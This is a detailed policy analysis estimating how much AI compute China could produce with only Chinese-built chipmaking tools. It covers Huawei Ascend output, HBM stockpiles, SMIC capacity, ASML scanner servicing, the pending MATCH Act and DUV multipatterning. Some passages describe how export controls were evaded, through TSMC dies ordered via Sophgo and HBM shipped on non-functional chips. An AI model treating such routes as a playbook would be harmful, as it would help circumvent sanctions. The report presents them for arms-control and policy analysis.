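# How much AI compute China could make with only Chinese-built chipmaking tools

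## What counts as an all-domestic AI chip, and how can its output be estimated?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the vast numbers of multiplications and additions used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia is the largest seller. China's leading alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, which relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for much of its silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Few if any of those will be made entirely with Chinese tools and components. SMIC prints its most advanced circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and many Ascends contain memory from South Korea or logic from Taiwan. The United States and its allies already restrict sales to China of the best chipmaking machines and memory. If China lost the rest of its foreign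 supply, it could make only as many chips as its own toolmakers and memory makers could support, and that number is much harder to estimate than today's output.

The answer matters especially for arms control. Many plans for verifying an AI treaty start by counting chips, because advanced chips depend on a handful of companies: ASML for lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC for wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory. Inspectors with access to those companies' order books could work out roughly how many accelerators exist and who bought them. A supply chain wholly inside China would bypass these companies, so its chips could become undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that a treaty party holds but has not reported to the others. This would matter if the supply chain made a few million chips a year, but hardly at all if it made a few thousand.

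### The parts of an accelerator

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which contains several dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of bonded memory dies beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and supply it to the logic die. The logic die and the HBM sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with no transistors but thousands of fine copper wires, which carry far more data than the wiring on an ordinary circuit board could. The package holds these parts together and connects them to the outside.

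Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, by Epoch AI's estimate, and two input/output dies. Of its two versions, the 950DT has four stacks of HBM, and the 950PR probably uses cheaper, slower memory. Huawei scheduled the Chinese launch of a commercial cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters for 30 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

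Logic, memory and packaging usually come from different factories with different machines. SMIC can make a logic die in Shanghai, but a memory shortage may still delay the accelerator.

### One layer in the fab

A chip factory, or fab, builds logic dies layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, a coating machine first spins a film of photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer, over the surface. The scanner, or lithography machine, then shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and its lens shrinks the image onto the resist. It prints one rectangle of about 26 by 33 mm at a time until it has covered the wafer, which limits a single logic die to roughly 850 mm². A developing fluid washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil of the pattern. An etching machine uses plasma to cut through the gaps in the stencil into the material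 underneath. Another machine deposits metal or insulator, a polisher flattens the result, and inspection tools check for defects and measure the width and position of the new lines.

The wafer then goes through these steps again, dozens of times over several months. Each new pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it, and the accuracy of that alignment is called overlay. At SMIC's current densities, an error of more than a few nanometres can connect a wire to the wrong neighbour or leave it disconnected.

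Lithography limits a fab's output because every patterned layer has to pass through a scanner, and scanners are so expensive that a fab buys as few as it can and arranges the other machines to keep them busy. SMIC is more constrained than most chipmakers because China has never been allowed to import scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML sells them. SMIC instead uses immersion DUV, which shines 193 nm light through a film of water under the lens. Its finest layers require multipatterning, which forms one layer using several exposures or extra etching steps. Each added exposure uses scanner time that could have gone to another wafer.

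To mass-produce AI chips, a lithography machine must be fast as well as precise. In 2025 the Hangzhou city government announced Xizhi, a Chinese machine that writes patterns with an electron beam and, according to officials, draws lines 8 nm wide. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that such a beam has to cross the wafer point by point. That is good enough for research, prototypes and making masks, but far too slow for volume production. Any claim about a new Chinese lithography machine therefore needs to include both how finely it prints and how many wafers it processes per hour, and announcements tend to omit the second number.

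### Wafer starts and yield

A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing. In an industry growing this fast, multiplying a year-end capacity figure by twelve greatly overstates the number of chips made that year, because capacity was lower in earlier months and chips take months to finish. When Epoch AI converts forecasts of Chinese memory capacity into Ascend chips, it treats each year's forecast as the rate reached in December and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Those two adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei could make with domestic HBM in 2026 by a factor of four.

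Yield is the share of dies, memory stacks or finished packages that work. For dies it depends steeply on size. If fatal defects fall at random with an average density D per unit of area, the chance that a die of area A escapes them all is

Y = e^(−D × A)

so doubling the area squares the survival rate. Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm². Suppose 70% of those dies work. The same density of defects would then leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Carrying the arithmetic further, the implied density is about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, which gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's previous accelerator, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 950. The 70% is an assumption and not a measurement, so none of these percentages is evidence about SMIC. They do show why Huawei would want smaller dies once it had to depend more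 on SMIC, which is Epoch AI's explanation for the change.

The formula also underestimates the number of usable dies, because a defect does not always ruin a die. Chip designers commonly switch off a faulty core and sell the chip with the remaining cores, so poor yield can reduce the chips' performance instead of their number. Lockwood's technical notes, which collect the specifications in Huawei's white papers, list the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores. Huawei gave an earlier chip, the 910B, fewer active cores than its predecessor. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed this to either poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

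### Four grades of "domestic"

News reports call a chip domestic for very different reasons, and much of the disagreement about Chinese output comes from mixing them up.

| Grade | What is Chinese | Figures of this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed | The design; the dies may come from anywhere | Huawei's total shipments to date |
| Chinese-made | Fabrication in China, on tools of any origin | Present capacity at SMIC and at Chinese memory makers; forecasts of "domestic" HBM |
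| All-domestic | Logic, memory and packaging, all on Chinese-built tools | Output that Chinese-built scanners could support, and the yearly totals and clusters that follow from it |
| All-domestic down to the components | The parts and materials of the tools as well | How long production would last if foreign parts and chemicals stopped arriving |

The same product can fall into more than one grade. Lockwood's notes list SMIC as the maker of the 910C's compute dies, while Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic and Korean memory inside. Both can be true of different batches. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips count only as Chinese-made because, according to CSIS, SMIC produced them on DUV machines that China had stockpiled from ASML before the export restrictions took effect.

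The same caution applies to memory, because Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output from "domestic" HBM counts stacks from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC regardless of whose machines made them. Most of the suppliers in its table of equipment for stacking and bonding dies are Austrian, German, Dutch, Japanese or American. A forecast for Chinese-made memory is therefore an upper limit on all-domestic memory, and may be well above the actual amount.

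The distinction between the last two grades matters for a treaty because a Chinese scanner with a foreign laser, or a Chinese fab that buys Japanese photoresist every month, still leaves evidence with a foreign supplier. That evidence is weaker than an order for ASML scanners and would be harder to turn into a count of chips, but a supply chain that is all-domestic down to the components would leave none.

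### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips vary too much in performance for a simple count to be a useful measure of output. Output is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. These operations use numbers eight bits long, a format AI companies now use widely for both training and running models. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second (1.979 PFLOPS) in the 8-bit format called FP8.

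Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, gave the Ascend 950 as 1 PFLOPS at FP8. The conversion is then

1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.51 H100e

or about half an H100 per chip. The exact figure depends on how many cores work. In Lockwood's notes the full 36-core version reaches 1,034 TFLOPS (0.52 H100e), the 32-core version 919 (0.46) and the 28-core version 804 (0.41). A server that Huawei lists with eight 950DTs delivers 6.43 PFLOPS in total, which is 0.80 per chip and matches the weakest of the three. A million Ascend 950s could therefore be anything from about 410,000 to 520,000 H100e. Half an H100 is a fair round number, perhaps a slightly generous one.

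The older 910C scores higher than the 950, at about 0.79 H100e. Xu said a system of 384 910Cs delivers up to 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 each. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 delivers 0.989 PFLOPS. The 910C has much more logic silicon than the 950, and many of its dies reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei's move towards Chinese fabrication has reduced the computing performance of each chip.

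H100e measures performance on paper, and its most important omission for China is memory bandwidth. The 950PR and 950DT get roughly the same score because they share a compute die, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Slower memory makes little difference when a language model processes a prompt. But when the model generates its answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth limits the speed. A country short of HBM could keep its H100e total up by shipping accelerators with slower memory, and half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 have slower memory.

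Networking matters too, because training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, and they sit idle when data arrives late. Huawei is strong in networking and plans systems that link 8,192 Ascends. But traffic between distant chips has to cross shared connections that may be congested, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well this works. Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI reports that changing the software framework on the same Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a training run on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site. On balance, H100e probably overstates how much Chinese chips can do in practice.

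*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes a better measure, an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues, in the context of monitoring, that the same accelerators can have entirely different capabilities when arranged differently. H100e is still the practical choice for estimating production because peak arithmetic is the one specification available for nearly every chip.

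### From factories to a yearly total

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one decides how many China can finish. Let L be the number of accelerators a year that the supply of logic wafers would allow, M the number that the supply of memory stacks would allow, and P the number that the packaging lines could assemble. With c for the compute of one accelerator in H100e, yearly output C is

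C = c × min(L, M, P)

The logic term is twelve times the monthly wafer starts, times the number of dies that fit on a wafer, times the yield, divided by the number of logic dies in each accelerator. The memory term is the number of working memory stacks divided by the number in each accelerator, which is four for the 950DT. Packaging losses then reduce the result. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages have come out working.

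Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fab starts 1,000 wafers a month for the 950DT. Each wafer has room for roughly 140 compute dies, of which about 50 work at a yield of 35%. That is enough for 25 accelerators, or 20 after packaging losses. Over a year, the fab supports 240,000 accelerators, or about 120,000 H100e, which need 1.2 million stacks of HBM. If memory makers can deliver only 600,000 stacks, output falls to 60,000 H100e however well the fab runs, and the surplus logic dies are stockpiled in a die bank for later packaging.

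Designers can ease the HBM constraint, within limits. The 950PR uses no HBM, which reduces its bandwidth, as described above. Huawei could also pair less memory with each unit of compute, but Epoch AI notes that this takes more logic per chip and could move the shortage from memory to SMIC's wafers.

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the scarcest input through 2028, and says its figures would still be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first. The assumption is reasonable if SMIC keeps its ASML scanners. Without them, L depends on how many immersion scanners China can build and how many wafers each can process, and it could well fall below M.

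## How much of China's present output depends on foreign dies, memory and tools?

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, up from an estimated 800,000 chips in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million. But Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is a poor guide to what China could make alone, because it counts the memory Huawei could get from every source, and much of that memory is Korean.

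The 2026 estimate has four parts. Counting a 950 as 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.79, they come to:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 240,000 of the chips, or 16%, use Chinese HBM, and they supply 14% of the compute. The 950PRs probably have Chinese memory too, but the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI infers that they use LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR and could be the supplier.

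### The dies from Taiwan

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Huawei got around them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered dies from TSMC as its own product and passed them on to Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers, which works out to about $170 a die.

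On paper, the die bank could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, provided at least 85% of the dies worked. A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the chips other than the 910Cs were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contain just under 2 million dies. Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million to allow for a fifth of the packages failing.

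Huawei also used SMIC dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. In September 2025 they also forecast that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months. If they were right about SMIC, Huawei could run out of TSMC dies without making fewer accelerators.

Chinese AI clusters also use foreign chips alongside their accelerators. The same analysts believe that TSMC makes the switches that link Ascends in Huawei's large systems, through shell companies, and that it has also made Huawei's data-centre processors. Counting only accelerators therefore understates how much a Chinese cluster depends on Taiwan. Moving production of the switches to SMIC would use wafers that could otherwise become Ascends.

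### The memory from Korea

Huawei had no comparable Chinese substitute for its foreign memory. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), giving suppliers until 31 December to comply. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in all, 7 million of them between those dates. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

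A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if none were wasted and no other company took a share. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and lost a fifth of those in packaging, which lowers the number to about 1 million 910Cs. It estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks on chips made in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same packaging losses. Epoch AI also estimates that memory smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in the table.

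The leftover stacks are mostly an older type, HBM2E, and hold 16 GB each. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 needs 24 GB stacks with more bandwidth, so the stockpile can't be used in it. This would explain why Huawei is still making 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the last of the stockpile to go into chips in 2026.

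The two groups' estimates for 2026 are much closer than they look. Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, which is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The larger total also includes chips that use slower memory, leftover stock or smuggled parts. Half of that total is 950PRs, which use slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei evidently considered it suitable at least for processing prompts.

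### Subtracting foreign parts

Analysts know about the foreign content mainly from teardowns, in which a laboratory opens the package, photographs the dies and compares their markings and layout with those of known products. To estimate a national total, an analyst also needs to know how many of the foreign parts Huawei acquired. Dividing that figure by the number of those parts in each accelerator, and allowing for losses, gives the number of accelerators they could supply.

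This method works well for the HBM of 2025. CXMT had shipped very little, so nearly every Ascend with HBM must have had foreign stacks, and the size of the stockpile sets a rough limit on how many there were. The method works badly for logic, because a 910C may have TSMC or SMIC dies, and opening one doesn't show the proportion across 653,000. A teardown also can't identify the tools used to make a die, since SMIC's dies would look much the same whether a Dutch or a Chinese scanner had printed them. It can therefore separate Chinese-made chips from foreign ones, but it can't identify chips made only with Chinese tools.

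Trade records cover some of what teardowns miss. Scanners are so expensive that large purchases affect national statistics. The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, by the economist Sander Tordoir, traces a jump in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to scanner purchases. But a shipment's value doesn't reveal the model, and a tool that travels through a third country may not appear as a Dutch export to China.

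Disguised goods are even harder to count. The Sophgo dies would have looked like a lawful sale to a Chinese designer. Patel and colleagues describe two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, that supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, presumably so that the buyer could remove the memory. To estimate how much HBM arrived this way, Epoch AI treated the two companies' monthly revenue above the normal level as smuggling and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, and changing the assumed price alone would change it substantially.

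### Why the official estimate for 2025 is so much lower

The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascends in 2025, about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited both estimates, and a press figure equivalent to 250,000 910Cs, in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its October 2025 investigation of toolmakers.

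Part of the gap arises because the two estimates cover different chips. The committee describes the official estimate as covering chips that Huawei was "indigenously manufacturing", while the 805,000 includes Ascends with TSMC dies. The die bank was large enough to supply most of the year's production, so both figures could be right, with SMIC logic in 200,000 of the 805,000 chips. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP omits that qualification and writes that Huawei "can produce" no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips, treating an estimate of Chinese-made chips as a limit on everything Huawei could ship.

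Sources also disagree about how many 910Cs SMIC could supply. To make 200,000, Huawei needs 400,000 working dies, or 500,000 to allow for packaging losses. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size, so even if only 18% of them worked, SMIC would need about 35,000 wafers a year, or 2,900 a month. That is about 6% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC at the end of 2025, which is essentially why they reject the official figure. SMIC's limit could be 200,000 only if it had far less capacity than they think, much worse yields, or too many orders for other chips. Phone processors do take priority at SMIC, because their smaller dies make more money.

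SemiAnalysis also overestimates in places. It claims that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but at 80 dies per wafer, even a perfect yield would give 1.6 million. On balance, 200,000 is a believable estimate of the number of 2025 Ascends with Chinese-made logic dies, but it is much too low as an estimate of what SMIC could have made if Huawei had had enough memory.

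### The imported scanners

SMIC's dies may be Chinese-made, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, ASML scanners still produce every advanced chip made in China. Most of them arrived recently. In McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress by a former White House official, China's purchases of immersion scanners rise from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 90 in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained China's share of ASML's immersion sales from company records. With worldwide totals from Tom's Hardware (129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025), it is possible to fill in the missing years roughly:

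| Year | Immersion scanners sold to China | Share of ASML's immersion units |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15–20 | not known |
| 2022 | 15–20 | 26% |
| 2023 | about 58 (inferred) | 45% |
| 2024 | 90 | 70% |
| 2025 | about 74 (inferred) | about 56% (inferred) |

The 2023 figure assumes that ASML sold as many immersion scanners worldwide as it did in 2024. The 2025 figure assumes that China's share of units fell in line with its share of ASML's system revenue, which went from 41% to 33%. Either figure could easily be off by ten or more scanners. Sales over the five years total roughly 250 scanners, on top of whatever China already had. Some of these are used to make memory rather than logic, and sales to China can include sales to foreign companies' fabs there.

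Until late 2023 Chinese fabs could buy ASML's best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The Dutch government then restricted all three, and Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Chinese companies switched to the older NXT:1980i and nearly tripled their orders for it between 2023 and 2024. The Dutch government still allowed certain Chinese firms to import the 1980i to make older kinds of chip, as Ball (2025) told Congress. But the 1980i can also make 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning, with some loss of speed and yield.

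ASML could also sell to many companies that its American competitors could not. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese firms then on US restriction lists, while the three big American toolmakers together sold them $786 million. ASML's sales were not necessarily illegal, because US lists mostly did not bind a Dutch company. Five restricted firms were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker the committee examined: SMIC's Beijing branch, the memory maker YMTC, and three companies that the committee ties to Huawei (SwaySure, PST and SiEn). US officials approved many sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and officials approved 110 and refused 22.

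The lists may not have mattered much. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One made advanced chips and was on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. The other officially made older chips and could import almost anything. When estimating capacity, it is therefore safer to assume that any immersion scanner in China can end up being used to make AI chips.

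### How much capacity the scanners support

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 and will rise to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP claims that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic at production volume. That is hard to reconcile with the 7 nm-class phone chips SMIC has shipped since 2023.

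At the 35% yield used in the earlier example, SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 14 million Ascend 950s a year, or about 7 million H100e. Nobody expects output close to that, because phone chips use much of the capacity and there is far too little HBM. With imported scanners, China can make far more logic dies than it has memory for.

Huawei's own fabs could add more. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Huawei's network of affiliated companies would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A year later they cited reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. That looks optimistic so far, because Epoch AI still attributes the 950's compute dies to SMIC. Another Shanghai company, Huali, is preparing its own 7 nm line, according to a Reuters report that the House Select Committee on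 the CCP cites. Huali's fab was not on the Entity List when the committee wrote, so it could still import much of what it needed.

### Running the scanners without ASML

A scanner needs replacement parts, software updates, repairs and engineers who know the machine. Since October 2022, US rules have stopped Americans from servicing any equipment at China's advanced fabs, but allied governments have largely left their own companies free to do so. McGuire told Congress that allied firms keep staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, said the company can service most of its machines in China but not with American spare parts. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. The House Select Committee on the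 CCP found no approvals among the applications it reviewed.

Predictions of how China's fabs would fare without foreign support are pessimistic. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if the US blocked sales and service for every tool with American content, existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". McGuire thinks China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML, but later in the same testimony he predicts only that advanced production would degrade. Both were arguing for tighter controls, and neither gives the failure rates for scanners in China that are needed to estimate when production would decline.

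The closest thing to a test suggests a slower decline. American companies stopped maintaining their etching, deposition and inspection machines at China's advanced fabs after the October 2022 rules. Four years later, SMIC is still making 7 nm-class chips and has added capacity. McGuire credits continued help from companies in US-allied countries, and he may well be right. American firms' Asian subsidiaries could also keep selling to some restricted fabs until the rules changed in December 2024. So SMIC never lost all outside support, and support for its scanners continued throughout. Still, a fab full of American machines kept running for well over six months after the makers' engineers left.

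The best evidence on scanners is a December 2025 Financial Times investigation, summarised by OODA Loop, which found that Chinese fabs had upgraded their ASML machines, notably the 1980i, to make advanced phone and AI chips. The fabs used parts from the secondary market and visiting outside engineers, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Engineers who can make a scanner more accurate can presumably fix many of its faults too. Tom's Hardware judges that the upgrades could recover a meaningful amount of advanced capacity. However, the upgrades still depend on a supply of parts, and a serious embargo would target the secondary market.

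Chinese fabs could then strip some machines to keep others going. TMTPost (2023) put the number of ASML machines in China at almost 1,400, but that includes older types without immersion, whose parts may not fit. The most useful machines to strip would be the 1980i scanners that Chinese companies bought for making older chips. China would then make fewer chips for cars and appliances, which a government set on AI might accept. Other tools may be easier to keep running. A speaker quoted in SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* claimed that Chinese copies of etching machines from the American company Lam Research had become so exact that spare parts were interchangeable. If so, a factory making the copies can also supply parts for the originals. China has no equivalent source of parts for ASML's lenses.

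Losing software support would have subtler effects. Patel and colleagues note that advanced chipmaking tools send operating data to the manufacturer's support staff. Without ASML's help in interpreting that data, Chinese engineers would have to find the causes of drifting alignment themselves. A scanner that has drifted a nanometre or two may still be usable for a chip's coarser layers. Alignment between layers would therefore probably worsen first, then yields on the finest layers would fall, and machines would become unusable only later.

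### The MATCH Act

A bill introduced in both chambers of the US Congress in April 2026 could test these predictions. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the administration press allied governments to deny licences for exporting equipment to listed Chinese fabs and for servicing the equipment already there. Tom's Hardware reports that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to comply, after which the United States would extend its own controls to their companies.

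ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the bill has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but its servicing provision is not settled. An amendment drafted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps a presumption of denial for exports but only requires a licence for servicing, so governments could keep approving repairs. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, and other supporters of tighter controls have called for a stronger measure. The servicing rule matters because China has already stockpiled hundreds of scanners, which a ban on new sales would not remove.

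The Dutch government opposes the whole bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Supporters have tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of 2026. But Senator Ruben Gallego considers the proposal too broad in its present form and has said that it may have to wait, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports. As of early December 2026, ASML can still service most of its machines in China.

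### Removing one layer at a time

Of the 1.5 million Ascends in the 2026 estimate, 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Without that HBM, Huawei would make 990,000 Ascends, or about 500,000 H100e. Three-quarters of those would be 950PRs with slow memory. The other 240,000 would have HBM and provide 120,000 H100e.

Removing TSMC's dies makes little further difference, because the remaining chips are all 950s, whose compute dies come from SMIC. The loss might affect the switches and processors that SMIC would then have to make.

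Losing ASML's service would probably take years to reduce Ascend production, because SMIC can make far more logic dies than Huawei has memory for. At a 35% yield, 990,000 Ascend 950s need only about 4,100 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's 60,000. If SMIC lost a quarter of its remaining capacity every year as scanners failed or were used for parts, after five years it could still start about 14,000 wafers a month, enough for more than 3 million 950s. The actual number of chips would be lower because yield would fall as the machines aged, and SMIC would have to put AI chips ahead of phone chips. Even so, Huawei could run short of HBM long before it ran short of logic dies.

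Without the imported scanners themselves, China could make almost none of its present output. SMIC would have no proven way to print the 950's logic in volume, and CXMT, which also stockpiled foreign tools, would lose machines it needs to make the memory. China's own immersion scanners are only now reaching fabs, and Tom's Hardware reports that the first ones are for testing on production lines rather than volume output.

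## How many wafers can one scanner process at 7 nm and 5 nm-class nodes?

A Chinese scanner that replaced an ASML machine at SMIC would have to expose each wafer dozens of times, because SMIC's finest patterns are well beyond what immersion DUV can print in a single exposure. The scanner's monthly output would depend on how fast it ran, how often it broke down, and above all how many exposures each wafer needed.

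### The limit of a single exposure

Chip engineers describe a set of parallel lines by its pitch, which is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The Rayleigh relation gives half of the finest pitch a scanner can print:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects the image, such as the angle of the illumination. According to *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, improvements in these three numbers made resolution about a hundred times finer over 35 years.

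Immersion DUV has almost nothing left to gain from any of them. The wavelength is fixed at 193 nm. The numerical aperture is 1.35, the highest in the industry according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, and without the film of water it could not exceed 1. For repeating lines, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, because the lines split the light into separate beams and the lens has to catch at least two of them to form an image. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore

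0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

which means a pitch of about 71 nm. Real machines come close. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, a product page, lists a resolution of 38 nm, or a pitch of 76 nm, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.27.

EUV has a much smaller numerical aperture, 0.33 on standard machines, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter. In 2017, the Belgian research centre imec printed lines at a 32 nm pitch in a single EUV exposure.

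### Printing lines closer together

SMIC reaches almost the same pitch without EUV. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured a wire pitch of 32.5 nm in a cross-section of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3.

The most obvious way to get past the limit is double exposure. The fab prints every second line and etches those lines into a hard layer. It then coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, prints the remaining lines in the gaps and etches again. Each exposure only has to print lines at twice the final pitch. But the second set of lines has to land exactly halfway between the first, and any error narrows one gap and widens the next.

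Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem. The scanner prints temporary ridges at twice the final pitch, and a deposition machine covers them with a thin film. An etching machine then removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the ridges. When the fab dissolves the ridges, each one leaves two thin walls that serve as the stencil for the final lines. The thickness of the film sets the spacing of the lines, so the scanner doesn't have to align a second set.

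Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the trick. The walls act as ridges for a second film, and each original ridge produces four lines. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements show where SMIC probably uses each method on N+3:

| Feature of N+3 | Final pitch | Likely method | Pitch the scanner prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | SAQP | 128 nm |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | SAQP | 130 nm |
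| Second layer of wires (M1) | 38 nm | SADP | 76 nm |
| Third layer of wires (M2) | 40 nm | SADP | 80 nm |
| Middle layers of wires (M4–M6) | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 80–82 nm |

The scanner never prints a pitch below 76 nm, the limit on ASML's product page.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning needs only one exposure to make its lines, and deposition and etching machines do the rest. But self-aligned methods can only make long parallel lines, and a circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to use more exposures to cut them. Chen (2024), in *Application-Specific Lithography*, counts three exposures for a layer of wires at a pitch of 38 nm, one for the lines and two for the cuts. A related method would take four. EUV can often print the lines and their ends together.

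Restricting a design to straight lines would also make a 10 nm die an estimated 15% larger, according to *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, a presentation by ASML's technology chief (van den Brink, 2014). The wiring would need six to eight immersion exposures across three layers, whereas EUV could pattern it with one exposure in one layer.

### Exposures per wafer

The same presentation lists 6 lithography steps at 28 nm, 8 at 20 nm, 23 at 10 nm, and 34 at 7 nm if every step uses immersion. Van den Brink expected EUV to reduce the 34 steps at 7 nm to 9.

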